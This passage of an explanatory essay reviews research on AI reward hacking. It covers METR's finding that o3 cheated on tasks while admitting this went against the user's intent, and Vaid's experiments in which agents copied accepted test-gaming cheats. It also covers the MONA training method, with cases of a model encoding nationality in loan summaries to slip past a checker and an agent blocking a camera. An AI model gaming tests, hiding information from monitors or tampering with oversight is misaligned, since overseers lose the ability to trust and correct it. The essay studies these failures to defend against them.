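o3 probably didn't simply misunderstand the tasks. After it planned the trick with the precomputed answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said its cheating was what the user wanted. In another test, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR told o3 that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. The model may have recognised that this story was made up, so the test doesn't establish what it would do if the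 stakes were real.

People who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. These people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

METR considered the cheating it saw fairly harmless because the models described what they were doing and the resulting programs usually failed in ways that were easy to notice. At Larkfield, an engineer who opened the page would see at once that it was still slow.

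### When agents see one another's work

Barak's arrangement relies on some AI components catching others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents can see how a checker has treated their teammates' work. Its 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions were not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault, so any agent that passed that test had cheated.

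When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of past submissions, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The main reason was one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

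Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

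Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company can therefore greatly reduce the problem by choosing a different model. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study, using different tasks, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's good record on one test may not carry over to other tests.

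The accepted cheat showed agents how to cheat, and they may also have inferred from it that cheating was allowed. Vaid found that adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, which suggests that approval mattered. Most agents still copied the method after being told it had been penalised, which suggests that seeing how to cheat mattered too.

In the experiment closest to Barak's arrangement, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna, the model that did the work, reviewed each submission and decided whether to accept it. This reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which supports Barak's defence of having one copy of a model monitor another. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats had been rejected.

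The reviewer caught most cheats, but its rejections did not stop the other agents from cheating. Suppose Larkfield's agents do 1,000 tasks and its reviewer misses one cheat in 172. If 7 percent of the agents cheat, the chance that at least one cheat gets through is about 33 percent. If 34 percent cheat, it is about 86 percent. A single accepted cheat in the shared record could then lead most of the other agents to cheat. The product agents at YouTube and Kuaishou also learn from shared records of past experiments, so a bad method could realistically spread this way among them, although these experiments did not test those systems.

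Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Larkfield could therefore start a new agent for each task, but this may not help if the habit comes from training. Vaid cites several studies, including *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which suggest that cheating learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks.

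Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label showed whether the system had accepted anything. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

Warnings helped most when they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 percent instead of 30. In smaller teams, a warning held cheating to 20 percent if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. If the record showed that it had been accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any code, and letting honest agents warn their teammates before the system accepts a cheat.

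These experiments made cheating unusually tempting because an honest agent could not pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem. The percentages therefore don't predict how often Larkfield's agents would cheat. The comparisons between groups are much stronger evidence, because the agents differed only in what they saw.

### Training an AI one step at a time

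Reviewers can only reject cheating they recognise. The method in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is meant to remove the incentive for some kinds of cheating, even when nobody would notice it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

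An early action therefore gets credit for making a later score easier to obtain, including by tampering. MONA removes the later rewards and favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here s is the current situation and rᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval, rᴬ, is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

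Suppose Larkfield's AI writes a speed test for the results page and then writes code to pass it. An engineer scores the test, which in turn scores the code.

| First step | Engineer's score for the test | Later score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Very easy test | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test because it leads to a higher total reward. MONA compares only the engineer's ratings of the two tests, 0.8 for the thorough one and 0.7 for the easy one, so it favours the thorough one. This works even if the engineer doesn't realise that the easy test is a trick, as long as she doesn't rate it above the thorough one.

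MONA is closely related to Bellman's short-term score, but it uses the overseer's approval as the estimate of the next state's long-run value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best long-term plan if this estimate were perfect. If approval equals the value that a human expert would go on to achieve from the next state, MONA does at least as well as the expert. An AI can therefore do work that pays off in ten years without being trained on the eventual results.

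The MONA paper also proves that ordinary training gives an AI an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current ones. An AI trained with MONA still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The proof covers only the incentives that this training creates, not other goals the AI might have picked up elsewhere.

This bears on Christiano's worry that late corrections lengthen an AI's horizon. Under MONA, Larkfield could tell its overseers about a timer trick it discovered after three months, so that they would give similar code less approval in future. But it would not lower the score of the code that had already used the trick. The AI's score would never depend on what people found out later, so training would give it no reason to hide evidence from them.

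### What MONA achieved

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three invented settings, giving both methods the same feedback.

| Task | How the AI could cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code to pass them | Write correct tests that are too easy | High scores, but poor results on hidden tests | Lower scores, but better results on hidden tests |
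| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hint at nationality in the summary | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and had only two steps. In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while an applicant's finances did so 70 percent of the time. Another AI checked the summaries for references to nationality and almost never found any. But the trained model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

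The AI probably didn't learn to do this from the check. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the AI behaved much the same way. They suspect that its earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the job and based approval on the copy's decision. The AI again learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary.

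That is awkward for a company that relies on A/B tests. If Larkfield's overseers simply based their approval on a change's test results, they would restore the incentive that MONA removes. Larkfield could still use A/B tests to decide what to launch, as long as it didn't train the AI on the results, much as Barak suggested.

MONA's drawback is that the AI won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They developed MONA for future AI whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and they don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

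Poor forecasts can also lead to tampering. In the camera task, the AI had to look further ahead to succeed when its overseer's forecasts were less accurate, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. Some intermediate horizons gave good results without tampering even when the forecasts were quite inaccurate, but a company would have to find one for its own work.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of code that detects the expected tests and returns the right answers, which is essentially how Vaid's agents cheated. If an agent could submit such a program in one step, MONA would stop it only if the overseer recognised the cheat. Larkfield could divide the work into smaller steps that are easier to judge, but that would require more forecasts.

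Later work on MONA is limited. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original team's released results for a neural network on the camera task. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5 percent of cases. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. This confirms what the released data contain, but Heath didn't rerun that experiment.

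Heath also replaced the perfect forecasts with ones from a simple learned model, which is closer to what a company would have. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and points out that an AI that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. So we don't yet know whether MONA works with realistic forecasts.

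### Which of Christiano's steps have appeared

Christiano's argument begins with the claim that training on outcomes rewards tampering. The MONA experiments show this directly, because the researchers watched ordinary training produce tampering. METR's evidence is less direct, because METR observed o3 only after training, but o3 is a model that people actually used.

People then penalise the tampering they catch. According to the research that METR and Vaid discuss, this can make cheating rarer, but strong training pressure can also teach models to hide it instead of stopping. METR suggests repairing the scoring software when a monitor finds a cheat, without punishing the model. For Larkfield, that would mean fixing the timer and then training the AI with it.

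None of these experiments shows the next step, in which correcting an AI for faults found months later gives it longer-term goals. In the MONA experiments, the researchers set the longer horizons themselves, and Vaid didn't train the agents. The experiments also don't show tampering that permanently prevents people from correcting AI systems.

Researchers could test the missing step on a small scale. They could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalising one only for tampering found immediately and the other also for tampering found in a later audit, then give both a chance to delete the logs before the next audit. If the second copy deleted them much more often, that would be the first direct sign in this line of work that late correction can lengthen a model's horizon.
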